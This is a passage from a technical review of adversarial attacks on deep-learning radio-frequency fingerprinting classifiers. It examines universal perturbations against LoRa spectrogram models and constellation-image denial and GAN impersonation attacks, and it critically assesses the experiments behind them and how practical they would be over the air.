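FGSM and PGD also need the spectrogram of the packet under attack, which exists only once the receiver has recorded the preamble. By then the attacker can no longer add a perturbation to that preamble by radio. The attacker could predict the spectrogram, since every LoRa device sends the same preamble, but would have to guess the noise and the precise effects of the channel. Ma and colleagues consider both methods impractical by radio for this reason, and also tested a universal perturbation, which an attacker can reuse on any packet. Albousayri and Hamdaoui raise the related objection that other input-specific attacks assume the attacker knows the exact sequence the classifier will receive.

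*SLPA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a single-line pixel attack, which alters only one line of a spectrogram. A line has a simpler physical meaning than thousands of scattered pixels, because a row is one frequency throughout the recording and a column is one moment across all frequencies. A steady tone would resemble an altered row and a short burst an altered column, although the tone would spread into neighbouring rows and the burst would usually affect two overlapping columns.

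According to Ma and colleagues, the single-line attack requires the attacker to query the victim's system, and they doubt that a victim would cooperate. But an access-control system may reveal its decisions anyway, because a device can often tell whether the network has admitted it. The attacker would then learn whether each attempt succeeded, though repeated failures could alert the operator.

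## One perturbation reused across transmissions

FGSM and PGD cannot start until a packet's spectrogram exists, which is too late for an attacker who has to transmit while the packet is still arriving. The universal adversarial perturbation that Ma and colleagues tested as an alternative is a single pattern v that changes the classifier's answer for most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea for photographs in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They set two conditions:

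‖v‖ ≤ ε

P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v. The second requires v to change the classifier's answer for at least a fraction 1 − δ of all inputs, so δ = 0.2 means at least 80%. The attacker computes v in advance and only has to add it to each input during the attack.

Like the earlier perturbations, v is a pattern of pixels that Ma and colleagues added to the finished spectrogram, not a radio signal.

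### The shortest step to a boundary

The algorithm builds v from small steps, each of which takes one input to the nearest boundary between two identities. Ma and colleagues found these steps with a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) published in *DeepFool*. For a linear classifier that decides between two devices by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest step to the boundary is

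r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The linear classifier in the earlier example had 10,000 weights of +1 or −1, and its total for one image was +50. Since ‖w‖² is 10,000, the shortest step to the boundary changes each pixel by 50/10,000 = 0.005, half the change FGSM made. DeepFool lengthens this step by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary instead of landing exactly on it.

With more than two devices, DeepFool estimates the distance to each of the others by dividing the gap between that device's score and the true device's score by how fast the gap closes. Suppose device B's score is 2 below the true device's and the gap closes by 4 per unit of movement, while device C's score is 1 below and the gap closes by 1 per unit. B is then 0.5 units away and C is 1 unit away, so DeepFool steps towards B. Neural networks are not linear, so it recalculates the gradients after each step and repeats until the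 predicted device changes. On two networks for ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's perturbations were on average 13 and 25 times smaller than those of FGSM, but took about ten times as long to compute.

### Adding the steps together

The attacker starts with v = 0 and a set of recorded packets, and then repeats four steps:

1. Take the next packet x. If the classifier already gives x + v a different identity from x, skip to the next packet.
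2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra step that carries x + v across a boundary, and add this step to v.
3. If v is now larger than ε, shrink it back to the limit.
4. After going through all the packets, measure the success rate. Stop if it has reached the target, or after a set number of passes.

Step 3 can undo earlier progress. Suppose images have two pixels and the length of v is limited to 4. The first packet crosses its boundary once v reaches 3 in the first pixel, so v becomes (3, 0). The second packet needs 4 in the second pixel, which makes v = (3, 4), with a length of 5. Shrinking v to length 4 gives (2.4, 3.2), and neither packet crosses. No v within this limit works for both packets, so the algorithm can fool at most one of them.

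On photographs, a single perturbation often works well across many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 photographs and limited its length to about 4% of a typical image's, or a PSR of −28 decibels. It changed the answers of six networks on 82% to 90% of photographs not used to compute it. On one of these networks, random patterns of the same length changed only 10% of answers.

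They attribute the difference to the geometry of the decision boundaries. For many photographs, the shortest steps across the boundaries lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed 38% of answers, so much of the effect comes from these directions and the rest from choosing the best one among them. LoRa spectrograms should suit the method at least as well, because they all show the same preamble and differ from one another far less than photographs do.

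### Computing the perturbation on a surrogate

An attacker without access to the victim's network can compute v on a surrogate model, relying on the two models having similar decision boundaries. Ma and colleagues call this attack black-box if the attacker knows neither the victim's data nor its network, and grey-box if the attacker knows one of them.

The black-box surrogates were smaller versions of the victim networks. The convolutional surrogate had three convolutional layers instead of five, and each recurrent surrogate had a layer of 128 units instead of 256. At a PSR of −30 decibels, the universal perturbation made the victim LSTM network misidentify 88.2% of packets.

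The "black box" attacker knew more than the term implies. Its recordings were new, but they came from the same ten transmitters and the same model of receiver, apparently the same unit. It had 36,000 packets per device, as many as the victim, and processed them in the same way. In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's scheme, this is closer to limited access than to no access. When the attacker used the victim's architecture but separate recordings, the attack worked almost as well as with full knowledge. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity of the two datasets, so the result does not show that the attack would work with very different data.

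### Why success stops at 90%

The success rate levelled off at 90% as the power of the universal perturbation rose. The linear classifier with two devices shows why. A perturbation that lowers the total for every image makes the classifier label device A's images as device B's, but it also moves device B's own images further from the boundary, so the classifier still labels those correctly. It therefore misidentifies only half of the packets, however strong the perturbation is.

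With ten devices, a strong universal perturbation sends every packet to one of them, which researchers call the dominant class. The packets of the other nine devices are then wrong, and those of the dominant device remain correct. If K devices send equal numbers of packets,

highest success rate = 1 − 1/K

The ceiling, at which the classifier is no more accurate than guessing, is 50% for two devices, 90% for ten and 98.5% for the 66 satellites in *PAST-AI*. The result of 88.2% is therefore almost as high as this kind of attack can go.

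The algorithm does not require a dominant class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who saw the same thing in photographs, suggested that some classes occupy larger regions of the input space. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) tested this in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, using a network that sorts short sound recordings into 12 classes of spoken command. In nine of ten trials, the perturbation moved most of the misclassified recordings to "left", "unknown" or both. They then classified a million random inputs to estimate the size of each class's region. The network labelled all of them "silence", which was never dominant. This is evidence against the size explanation, but it is not decisive because random inputs cover only a small and unnatural part of the space.

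They found better support for the idea that the perturbation itself resembles the dominant class. When they gave the network the perturbation alone, the network assigned it to the dominant class with high confidence. They also computed patterns that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class. Adding these patterns to recordings fooled the network on 17% to 33% of the recordings on average, depending on the class, and the network assigned most of those recordings to the chosen class.

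Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about photographs in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They compared the network's scores for a perturbed photograph with its scores for the photograph and the perturbation separately. With a universal perturbation, the combined scores followed those of the perturbation, and the photograph acted as background noise. With a PGD perturbation made for one photograph, the scores followed the photograph more closely, and the perturbation alone acted like noise. *FG-UAP* (2022) adds that each network tested most often assigned perturbed photographs to the class it gave the perturbation alone.

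In fingerprinting, a universal perturbation works somewhat like a forged fingerprint laid over the real one, except that the attacker cannot choose whose fingerprint it is. Ma and colleagues write that the attack could probably impersonate any device, but their success rate counts any misidentification as a success, so it cannot support that claim. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed universal perturbations for chosen classes of photographs, and an attacker could try the same on spectrograms.

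Using more than one perturbation would raise the limit on the attack's success rate. Gazit and colleagues optimised separate universal waveforms for different classes in their attack on drone detectors. Two perturbations with different dominant devices would be enough against ten LoRa devices, provided the attacker knew when the first dominant device was about to transmit.

### The price of reuse

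A universal perturbation needs more power than one made for a single packet, because it cannot be the smallest effective change for every packet. At −40 decibels, FGSM and PGD fooled both recurrent networks on nearly all packets, while a universal perturbation computed with the same knowledge of the victim fooled the LSTM on about 80% and the GRU on about 60%.

The convolutional network was much harder to attack this way. A universal perturbation at −16 decibels succeeded 83.8% of the time, slightly less than the 87.2% that FGSM achieved at −54 decibels. The universal perturbation had about 6,300 times the power, changing the image's amplitude by 16% instead of 0.2%.

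A better algorithm might find a smaller perturbation, because the 2016 method stops at the first one that reaches the target. Researchers are still improving the method. For example, *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version with added random noise.

### Transfer between networks

The surrogates described so far had nearly the same structure as the victims. Ma and colleagues next tried every combination of their six networks. Here, 1 marks the victims' original designs and 2 marks the smaller versions. The table's rows show the network under attack, and its columns show the network used to compute the perturbation.

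| Network under attack | From CNN1 | From CNN2 | From LSTM1 | From LSTM2 | From GRU1 | From GRU2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 90% | 52.3% | 68.4% | 78.5% | 78% | 86.8% |
| CNN2 | 57.4% | 89.9% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 72.9% | 87.1% |
| LSTM1 | 81.2% | 86.1% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.1% |
| LSTM2 | 80.2% | 80.4% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GRU1 | 74.2% | 74.5% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GRU2 | 64.6% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 87.2% | 90% | 90% |

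Perturbations transferred between the recurrent networks with almost no loss of effectiveness. They were generally less effective when transferred between convolutional and recurrent networks, with success rates from 49.4% to 87.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the similar architectures of LSTM and GRU networks, which work differently from convolutional networks.

The two convolutional networks do not fit this explanation. They differ by only two layers, yet perturbations made for one succeeded against the other on just 52.3% and 57.4% of packets, less than either network's perturbations achieved against any recurrent network. A network's sensitivity to perturbations may matter more than its similarity to the network they were made for. Attacks on the LSTM succeeded at −40 decibels about as often as attacks on the convolutional network did at −16. If the same power was used throughout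 the table, a perturbation strong enough to reach 90% on a convolutional network could also have succeeded against the recurrent ones, even if it was poorly suited to them. The paper does not state the PSR, so it is hard to tell how much of the recurrent networks' 90% reflects good transfer and how much reflects excess power.

Some transfer between networks is expected, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns. Vadillo and colleagues summarise one theory, in which data contain features that help classification but can be reversed by a tiny change. If two networks rely on the same feature, an attacker who alters it will make both fail. This theory may explain universal perturbations less well than others, since *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) finds that they exploit these fragile features less than perturbations made for one image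 do. Universal perturbations could also transfer through the shared directions and dominant patterns described above, if separately trained networks have them in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, changed at least 53% of the answers from each of five other such networks.

Perturbations made for single inputs have transferred poorly in other wireless tasks. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) examines networks that recognise people's activities from how their bodies disturb WiFi signals. Perturbations computed on one network with a variant of PGD almost never fooled another when they were 40 decibels weaker than the signal. Even at 5 decibels below the signal, average success was 14.5% and 22.1% on two of the datasets. In the Bluetooth tests of Albousayri and Hamdaoui, PGD with a large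 perturbation limit produced the chosen identity in about 63% of cases when they computed the perturbations on the victim's own network, but did much worse when they used a surrogate. Their attack was targeted, which is harder, so reuse alone does not explain the contrast with LoRa.

### Later days and other devices

Universal perturbations are more practical if the attacker does not have to recompute them often. Ma and colleagues computed theirs from packets recorded in August 2022 and added them to packets recorded on five days between 28 December and 6 January. Success rates fluctuated but did not fall noticeably over those four months. The victim's networks stayed the same throughout, so the test does not cover the case where an operator retrains the classifier in the meantime.

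The researchers then had the victim's new networks identify a second group of ten devices, all LoPy4 boards, while the attacker still used the first group. At −25 decibels, a perturbation computed on the smaller GRU network made the victim's GRU network misidentify more than 75% of packets. An attacker might therefore not need to record any packets from the victim's devices.

This is possible because an untargeted attack only has to add a pattern that both networks treat as a trait of the hardware, so the networks don't need to have any identities in common. But the attacker can't tell from the surrogate which of the victim's devices will be dominant, and so would not know which address to claim.

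The two groups were also fairly similar. All of the victim's devices used one type of board, as did half of the attacker's. Both groups used the same carrier frequency, bandwidth, spreading factor and model of receiver. A different spreading factor would change the width of the spectrogram, so the perturbation would no longer fit the image.

No one appears to have replicated the universal LoRa attack on another radio standard or with more than ten devices. In the closest later work, Albousayri and Hamdaoui used up to 31 Bluetooth devices, but they copied a target's hardware impairments instead of computing a universal perturbation. Their success rate fell as they enrolled more devices, to between 39.6% and 50.3% with all 31, because the attack had to produce one particular identity. An untargeted universal perturbation only has to cause a misidentification, and its maximum success rate would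 rise to almost 97% with 31 devices.

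## Altered and generated constellation images

Ma and colleagues added their perturbations to spectrograms. Papangelo and colleagues also used direct injection, but with constellation images. They altered genuine images for denial of identification and generated entire images to impersonate a chosen device.

### Six transmitters on one cable

The testbed had seven USRP X310 software-defined radios. Radio 1 received, and radios 2 to 7 took turns sending it a BPSK signal at 900 MHz through a coaxial cable. The cable kept random changes in the radio path out of the data, which suited the assumption that the attacker controls the channel completely. The team made 78 recordings, in 13 runs of six, and trained ResNet-18 on images of 100,000 samples each. Without an attack, the classifier identified all six transmitters with an accuracy of 1.

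These seem to be the recordings from the first cable experiment of AlHazbi and colleagues. Both studies describe 78 recordings in 13 runs, with the same model of radio, type of cable, transmission power and receiver gain. If the recordings are the same, both radios restarted after each one. Perfect accuracy would then be a little surprising, because AlHazbi and colleagues needed five training runs to exceed 0.9 on a run left out of training.

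Papangelo and colleagues do not say how they split their images between training and testing. Each recording in the earlier dataset has more than 144 million samples, enough for about 1,440 images. If the software picked the test images at random, nearly all of them had close neighbours in the training set from the same five minutes of recording. The classifier would then have passed only an easy test before it was attacked.

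### Changing the counts

For the denial attack, the software added a random whole number between −ε and ε to each element of an image layer, with ε ranging from 1 to 5. A change of +1 means one more sample in that tile. The team set three constraints to make the altered images hard to detect:

- Every pixel value had to stay between 0 and 255.
- The pixel values had to add up to a total consistent with the number of samples in the image.
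- The image had to look like one made from a BPSK signal.

They do not explain how they restored the total after the random changes, or how they decided whether an image still looked like BPSK.

At ε = 1, the classifier misidentified every image from device 5 but made hardly any errors on the other five devices. At ε = 5, the attack's success rate was about 0.79 for device 6, higher for devices 5 and 7, and much lower for devices 2, 3 and 4. The attack caused all of these errors, since the classifier had made none beforehand. Papangelo and colleagues do not report which devices the classifier chose instead.

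### How many samples have to move

A perturbation of strength 1 corresponds to one count, which is 0.4% of a pixel's brightness range but about half the average count per tile, since the image spreads 100,000 samples over 50,176 tiles.

When the grid covers the whole I/Q plane, nearly all the tiles are empty. At ε = 1, the weakest version of the attack, each empty tile is equally likely to receive −1, 0 or +1. A tile can't hold fewer than zero samples, so the first constraint turns −1 into 0. One tile in three therefore gains a sample, which makes about 16,700 in total. The second constraint fixes the number of samples, so these must come from the crowded tiles, and the attack moves about a sixth of all samples.

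For any ε, the average gain per empty tile is

(1 + 2 + … + ε) / (2ε + 1) = ε(ε + 1) / (2(2ε + 1))

Multiplying by 50,176 gives the number of samples that must move:

| ε | Average gain per tile | Samples to move, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 16,700 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 30,100 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 43,000 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 55,800 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 68,400 |

Papangelo and colleagues do not give these numbers. At ε = 4 and above, the attacker has to move more than half of the samples, which exceeds the N/2 rule of thumb for mixing in another radio's samples unnoticed. An attacker who can move that many samples may not need a special perturbation.

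The calculation assumes that the software altered only one layer of the image. If it altered all three colour layers independently, and their combined values had to equal the sample count, the attack at ε = 5 would need about 205,000 samples, twice as many as the image contains.

The number of empty tiles affects how far samples must move but barely affects how many must move, because a full tile is just as likely to gain samples as an empty one. On a plane 2.4 units wide, most of the 16,700 samples would end up where BPSK samples normally never fall. The attacker could keep the bits readable by leaving every sample on its own side of the vertical axis, but spreading the samples evenly over each side would still change the waveform by about 13% of the signal's power, a PSR of −9 decibels. At ε = 5 the PSR would be about −3 decibels. Such images hardly resemble BPSK, so it is difficult to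 see how they could have met the third constraint on such a wide grid.

The grid may have been much tighter. Papangelo and colleagues write that they divided the plane separately for each symbol, which suggests that they fitted the tiles to each cloud. Most samples would then only have to move to a nearby tile. However, if a cloud is 0.2 units wide, each tile is only 0.0009 units wide, and the attacker would have to place samples to within 0.00045 units. The team argues that the half-tile margin makes attacks on images much more realistic than attacks on raw samples, but a tight grid would remove most of that margin.

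### Gradient attack or random noise

Papangelo and colleagues call the denial attack FGSM, but the procedure they describe does not use a gradient. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, using the gradient to choose the direction that raises the classifier's error. They may have used the gradient without saying so, but the sample count makes standard FGSM unlikely. If the gradient were positive for half of the empty tiles, FGSM at ε = 5 would add about 125,000 samples to an image that has 100,000. The experiment therefore probably used either random changes, as described, or a modified form of FGSM.

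The distinction matters because random noise is usually weaker than an aligned perturbation by a factor of about √50,176 = 224 for an image of this size. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that this square-root rule typically also holds for uniform noise if the decision boundaries are nearly flat near the data. Their analysis also predicts that image classifiers tolerate rounding of pixel values well, and a change of at most one count is about as small as a rounding change. If the changes were random, a real gradient attack could probably have caused the same errors by altering far fewer tiles.

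Yet ordinary noise does not easily explain why every image from device 5 failed at ε = 1. Near a single flat boundary, noise that averages zero pushes an image away from the boundary as often as towards it, so it should change at most about half of the answers. (It could change more if boundaries with several other devices were close by.)

Clipping at zero may explain this. It removes the negative changes from empty tiles but keeps the positive ones, so every image gains the same faint haze, averaging a third of a sample per tile. For example, if a linear classifier had 51% of its pixel weights at +1 and 49% at −1, the haze would shift its total by about 334, while the random variation around the haze would typically shift it by only 106. Restoring the sample count also removes about a sixth of the samples from the clouds in every image. The training images presumably had neither effect.

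If this explanation is right, the experiment mostly measured how the network responds to a hazy background. A fair test would compare three versions of each image: one with haze alone, one with random changes that average zero, and one with a perturbation computed from the gradient. Ma and colleagues included a random-noise baseline of this kind in their spectrogram experiments.

### The comparison with raw samples

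Papangelo and colleagues also attacked a network designed by Hamdaoui and colleagues that classifies raw I/Q samples. They used the same recordings and perturbations from 0.001 to 0.1 millivolts. Larger perturbations again succeeded more often, and some devices, including device 7, were more vulnerable than others. The team concluded that both kinds of system are vulnerable, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

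The results cannot show which system is more robust, because one perturbation is measured in samples per tile and the other in volts. The team does not give the signal's voltage, so the raw perturbation cannot be converted into a PSR. Even if it could, the two scales would not match. Shifting every sample sideways by a tenth of a tile changes the whole raw input but moves only about one sample in ten into another tile, while changing a pixel by one count may require a sample to cross half the plane. To rank the two systems, researchers would have to alter the waveform itself and give the same altered waveform to both.

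They would also need each system's error rate without an attack. That rate may have been high for raw samples, because AlHazbi and colleagues found that restarts between training and testing sharply reduced accuracy.

### Training a generator

For impersonation, Papangelo and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

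Albousayri and Hamdaoui credit Merchant and colleagues with some of the first work on forging raw I/Q samples this way. Deng and colleagues later added a model of the power amplifier to make the forgeries more physically realistic. Both groups assumed the attacker had full access to the victim's classifier.

GANs are hard to train, partly because the discriminator can become too good. Once it classifies every generated image as fake with near certainty, a slightly better image gets almost the same score, so the generator has no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues expect this problem with the channel-resistant features they forge, because these features are so distinctive that the discriminator quickly becomes overconfident. They therefore used a variational autoencoder, which can generate new examples without a discriminator.

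Papangelo and colleagues kept the GAN but chose a version designed to avoid this problem, the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) introduced the penalty. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If each image is a single pixel, always 10 in real images and 4 in generated ones, the distance is 6. If the generator improves and produces 9, the distance falls to 1, whereas an ordinary discriminator might reject 4 and 9 with equal confidence.

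A network called the critic replaces the discriminator. It gives each image a score D, which can be any number, and training minimises its loss:

L_critic = mean D(G(z)) − mean D(x) + λ · mean (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers and G(z) is the image the generator makes from them. The first two terms lower the loss when the critic scores real images above generated ones. With these terms alone, the critic could keep lowering its loss just by scaling up all its scores. The third term prevents this by raising the loss when the slope of the critic's score differs from 1. The software measures the slope at x̂, a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one. Gulrajani and colleagues set λ to 10 in all their experiments.

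The generator's loss is simply

L_generator = −mean D(G(z))

so the generator learns to make images with high scores.

In the one-pixel example, a critic that uses the pixel value as its score has a loss of 4 − 10 = −6, with no penalty. Doubling the scores would change the first two terms to 8 − 20 = −12, but it would also raise the slope to 2 and add a penalty of 10, giving a worse total of −2. With the first critic, the generator's loss is −4 when it produces a 4 and −9 when it produces a 9. The loss falls with every step towards the real value, even when real and generated images are easy to tell apart.

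The original Wasserstein GAN limited the critic's slope by clipping its weights. Gulrajani and colleagues found that this made critics too simple and could cause gradients to vanish or explode. Their algorithm updates the critic five times for every generator update. They left batch normalisation out of the critic because it makes an image's score depend on the others in the batch, whereas their gradient penalty applies to each image separately.

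The generator in the constellation experiment enlarges its random input in stages to a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels. The critic reduces an image in stages to a single number. Papangelo and colleagues trained six generators, one for each transmitter, and used each to produce 350 images. They gave all 2,100 images directly to the classifier.

### What the attacker had to start with

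The training images came through the victim's own receiver, so the generators could learn its distortions along with those of the transmitters. An attacker with a different receiver would not have this advantage. Albousayri and Hamdaoui rebuilt the autoencoder attack of Xu and colleagues and tested it on Bluetooth devices. The attack performed very well when the attacker had both the victim's receiver and its classifier, but it failed without the classifier, even with the receiver. The constellation attack might depend less on the classifier, since its generators seem to have learned only from images, but nobody has tested it with a second receiver.

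Papangelo and colleagues also did not test the generated images on a second classifier. Such a test can reveal whether a generator has learned a fingerprint or only the weaknesses of one network. *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports this kind of test for raw signals. A generator trained against one network fooled a similar network about equally well but was much less effective against two other designs. The study concludes that the generator had learned to produce adversarial examples, not the actual fingerprints.

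It is also unclear whether the generated images could have come from real samples. Papangelo and colleagues describe the three constraints only for the denial attack. A generator can easily produce an image with fractional counts or counts that do not add up to 100,000.

A stored genuine image would work as well as a generated one for direct injection. A generated image is more useful as a plan for a transmitter, because it specifies how many samples should fall in each tile. The attacker could get a similar plan by averaging the recorded images, and Papangelo and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

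### Which answer counts as correct

On the generated images, the classifier's accuracy was below 0.32 for devices 3, 5 and 7. For devices 2, 4 and 6, it fell by no more than 0.18 and stayed at 0.82 or higher. Papangelo and colleagues conclude that an attacker can impersonate devices 3, 5 and 7 but not devices 2, 4 and 6.

| Device | Altered images, ε = 1 | Altered images, ε = 5 | Accuracy on generated images |
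|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Little effect | Limited effect | At least 0.82 |
| 3 | Little effect | Limited effect | Below 0.32 |
| 4 | Little effect | Limited effect | At least 0.82 |
| 5 | All misidentified | More than 0.79 misidentified | Below 0.32 |
| 6 | Little effect | About 0.79 misidentified | At least 0.82 |
| 7 | Little effect | More than 0.79 misidentified | Below 0.32 |

The meaning of the last column is uncertain because a forged image has no obvious correct label, and this closed-set classifier could not label an image as a forgery.

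Papangelo and colleagues apparently count the classifier's answer as correct if the forgery does not pass as the device it imitates. By that measure, impersonation succeeded more than 68% of the time for devices 3, 5 and 7, and at most 18% of the time for the others. But software normally computes accuracy by comparing the classifier's answer with the image's label. If the images from device 3's generator were labeled "device 3", an accuracy below 0.32 would mean that fewer than a third of them passed as device 3. Devices 2, 4 and 6 would then be the easy ones to impersonate, with success rates of at least 82%.

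The first interpretation fits the paper's conclusions, but it implies that three of the generators achieved very little. With six devices, random inputs would pass as a chosen device about 17% of the time on average. A generator trained on a device's own images should do clearly better than that, unless its training failed.

When Papangelo and colleagues later compare the two attacks on device 6, they give a success rate of about 0.5 for the generated images. This fits neither interpretation of an accuracy of at least 0.82, which implies a success rate of at most 0.18 under the first and at least 0.82 under the second. Albousayri and Hamdaoui avoid this ambiguity in their own experiments by reporting the share of forged signals that the victim's classifier assigns to the target device.

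### Why some devices may be easier to attack

Papangelo and colleagues attribute the differences to how steady each device's samples are over time. In their view, less steady samples produce a looser profile, which lets more forgeries through.

This explanation is plausible for impersonation, but it does not account for the denial results. A loose profile should also tolerate small changes to the device's own images, so the devices that are easiest to impersonate should be the hardest to disrupt. Yet Device 5, described as one of the easiest to impersonate, had every image misclassified under the weakest perturbation. The region a classifier assigns to a device can be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so both results could be true, but then a single scale from strict to loose cannot explain them.

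The results for device 5 are easier to reconcile under the other interpretation of accuracy. If its region is narrow, both slightly altered genuine images and slightly imperfect forgeries fall outside it. The same would apply to device 7. Devices 3 and 6 do not fit either interpretation well, since each was vulnerable to only one of the two attacks.

The paper does not report how much each device's samples varied, though comparing a device's average images across the 13 runs could measure this. Even if the three devices that varied most were also the three most vulnerable, that would be only moderate evidence of a link. There are 20 ways to choose three devices out of six, so the two groups would match by chance one time in 20.

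Image classifiers are also easier to attack on some classes than on others, for reasons unrelated to radio hardware. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that pictures of birds and cats were easier to attack than pictures of frogs and trucks, and attributed this to similar classes having closer decision boundaries. If device 5's fingerprint resembled another radio's, a small change could push its images across the boundary no matter how steady the device was. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports large differences between classes even when each has the same number of training images.

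Some devices could also appear robust because the classifier defaults to them, as it does to the dominant device under a universal perturbation. The haze in the altered constellation images could have a similar effect. A single default device could not explain why devices 2, 3 and 4 all appear robust, but the classifier may default to different identities for images from different devices. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* reports similarly consistent confusions after a domain shift. A table of the identities assigned to the altered images would show whether this happened.

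The pattern may also be specific to one trained network. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting values can learn different decision boundaries. Papangelo and colleagues mention randomness in how the models form but do not report repeating the training. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained seven victim classifiers and seven surrogates, and averaged their direct-injection results over all 49 combinations. Repeating the constellation experiment this way, with new generators each time, would show whether device 5 is always the weakest.

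## Carrying an attack over the air

No published impersonation attack on image-based fingerprinting appears to have created a radio signal that produces the planned image at the victim's receiver and still carries a readable message. Researchers have solved parts of this problem for other kinds of classifier.

### From an image back to a waveform

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls the general form of this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. An attacker who knows how the classifier's input should change may not know how to change the real object behind it, because there is no one-to-one mapping from the input back to the object. The changed object must also be valid and realistic, which in radio means a signal that hardware can send and a receiver can decode.

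Many waveforms produce the same constellation image, since the image records neither the order of the samples nor their exact positions within the tiles. The message limits which of these waveforms an attacker can use. In BPSK, a sample that encodes a one must land to the right of the vertical axis, and a sample that encodes a zero must land to the left. If the planned image has 52,000 samples on the right and 48,000 on the left, the message needs ones and zeros in the same proportion. This constraint disappears in systems that mirror the left cloud onto the right one. For an attacker who sends complete packets, keeping them decodable is a mild restriction, since the hardware's traces are much smaller than the errors a receiver tolerates.

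An attacker who transmits on top of someone else's packet has far less freedom. The two waves add up at the receiver, so each of the victim's samples moves by whatever the attacker's wave contributes at that instant. Unless the attacker can predict the victim's bits, the two contributions are independent. The distribution of the received samples is then the convolution of the two separate distributions:

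p_received = p_victim ∗ p_attacker

If the attacker's signal adds +0.01 or −0.01 along the I axis at random, each of the victim's clouds becomes two overlapping copies, 0.02 apart. Such interference can shift or smear a cloud, but it cannot tighten one or move samples from one chosen tile to another. An independent jammer therefore could not reproduce the denial attack of Papangelo and colleagues, which added and removed samples tile by tile.

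### How accurately samples have to land

Papangelo and colleagues argue that images make attacks much more realistic, because a sample only has to land within l/2 of a tile's centre. They did not test this over the air or in simulation, and they left precise control of samples at the receiver to future work.

Noise uses up most of this margin. On a plane from −1 to 1 with 224 tiles per side, l/2 is about 0.0045. Suppose the signal has a power of 1 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 40 decibels. The noise then has a power of 0.0001, half of it along each axis, so a typical error along one axis is σ = √0.00005 ≈ 0.0071. That already exceeds the margin. If the attacker aims a sample at the exact centre of a tile, the probability that it lands in that tile is

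P = [ erf( l / (2√2 · σ) ) ]²

where erf is the error function, which here gives the probability that a bell-shaped error stays within half a tile along one axis. The square accounts for the two axes.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical error per axis | Samples that land in the intended tile |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 0.0022 | 91% |
| 40 dB | 0.0071 | 22% |
| 30 dB | 0.022 | 2.5% |
| 20 dB | 0.071 | 0.25% |

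Many wireless links operate below the last row of the table. Fitting the grid to the clouds further reduces the chance of hitting the intended tile, because the tiles shrink along with the noise. In the earlier example, the fullest tile held about eight of 100,000 samples, so even a sample aimed at the middle of the cloud would hit its tile less than once in 10,000 attempts.

However, the attacker may not need to hit individual tiles. Noise also scatters the genuine device's samples, and the image records only how many samples land in each tile. When noise moves one sample out of a tile, it may well move another in. If the forged and genuine samples have the same distribution before the noise, and the noise is equally strong, each tile has the same expected count in both images. A tile with an expected count of 100 will typically be off by about 10 in any given image, whether the device or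 the attacker sent the signal.

Errors that all the samples share matter most, such as a DC offset or I/Q imbalance in the attacker's own transmitter. Random noise largely averages out. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the centre of a cloud of 100,000 samples is uncertain by only 0.00007, about a sixtieth of the half-tile margin, l/2. Shared errors do not average out, so the image could reveal one far smaller than l/2. The attacker therefore has to control them more precisely against a classifier that uses images than against one that uses a short stretch of raw samples.

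Noise also limits which images an attacker can deliver, because it blurs detail finer than the typical error. If the attacker planned an image whose columns of tiles were alternately fuller and emptier, about 6% of the contrast would remain at 40 decibels and practically none at 30. Smooth clouds like those of a real device would survive much better than a perturbation that changes each pixel separately. The attacker also cannot sharpen a cloud, so if the operator enrolled a device at 40 decibels and the forgery arrives at 30, the forged cloud is about three times as wide as the enrolled one.

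### What the channel and the transmitter add

The radio path changes a signal far more than a transmitter's flaws do. In *Gauge-Invariant Bilinear Deep Unfolding for Cross-Domain Specific Emitter Identification*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) put the effect of echoes at roughly the power of the signal itself, and the hardware's nonlinear distortions at 25 to 40 decibels below the carrier, or about 6% to 1% of its amplitude. An attacker could therefore copy every hardware flaw and still deliver an unrecognisable signal.

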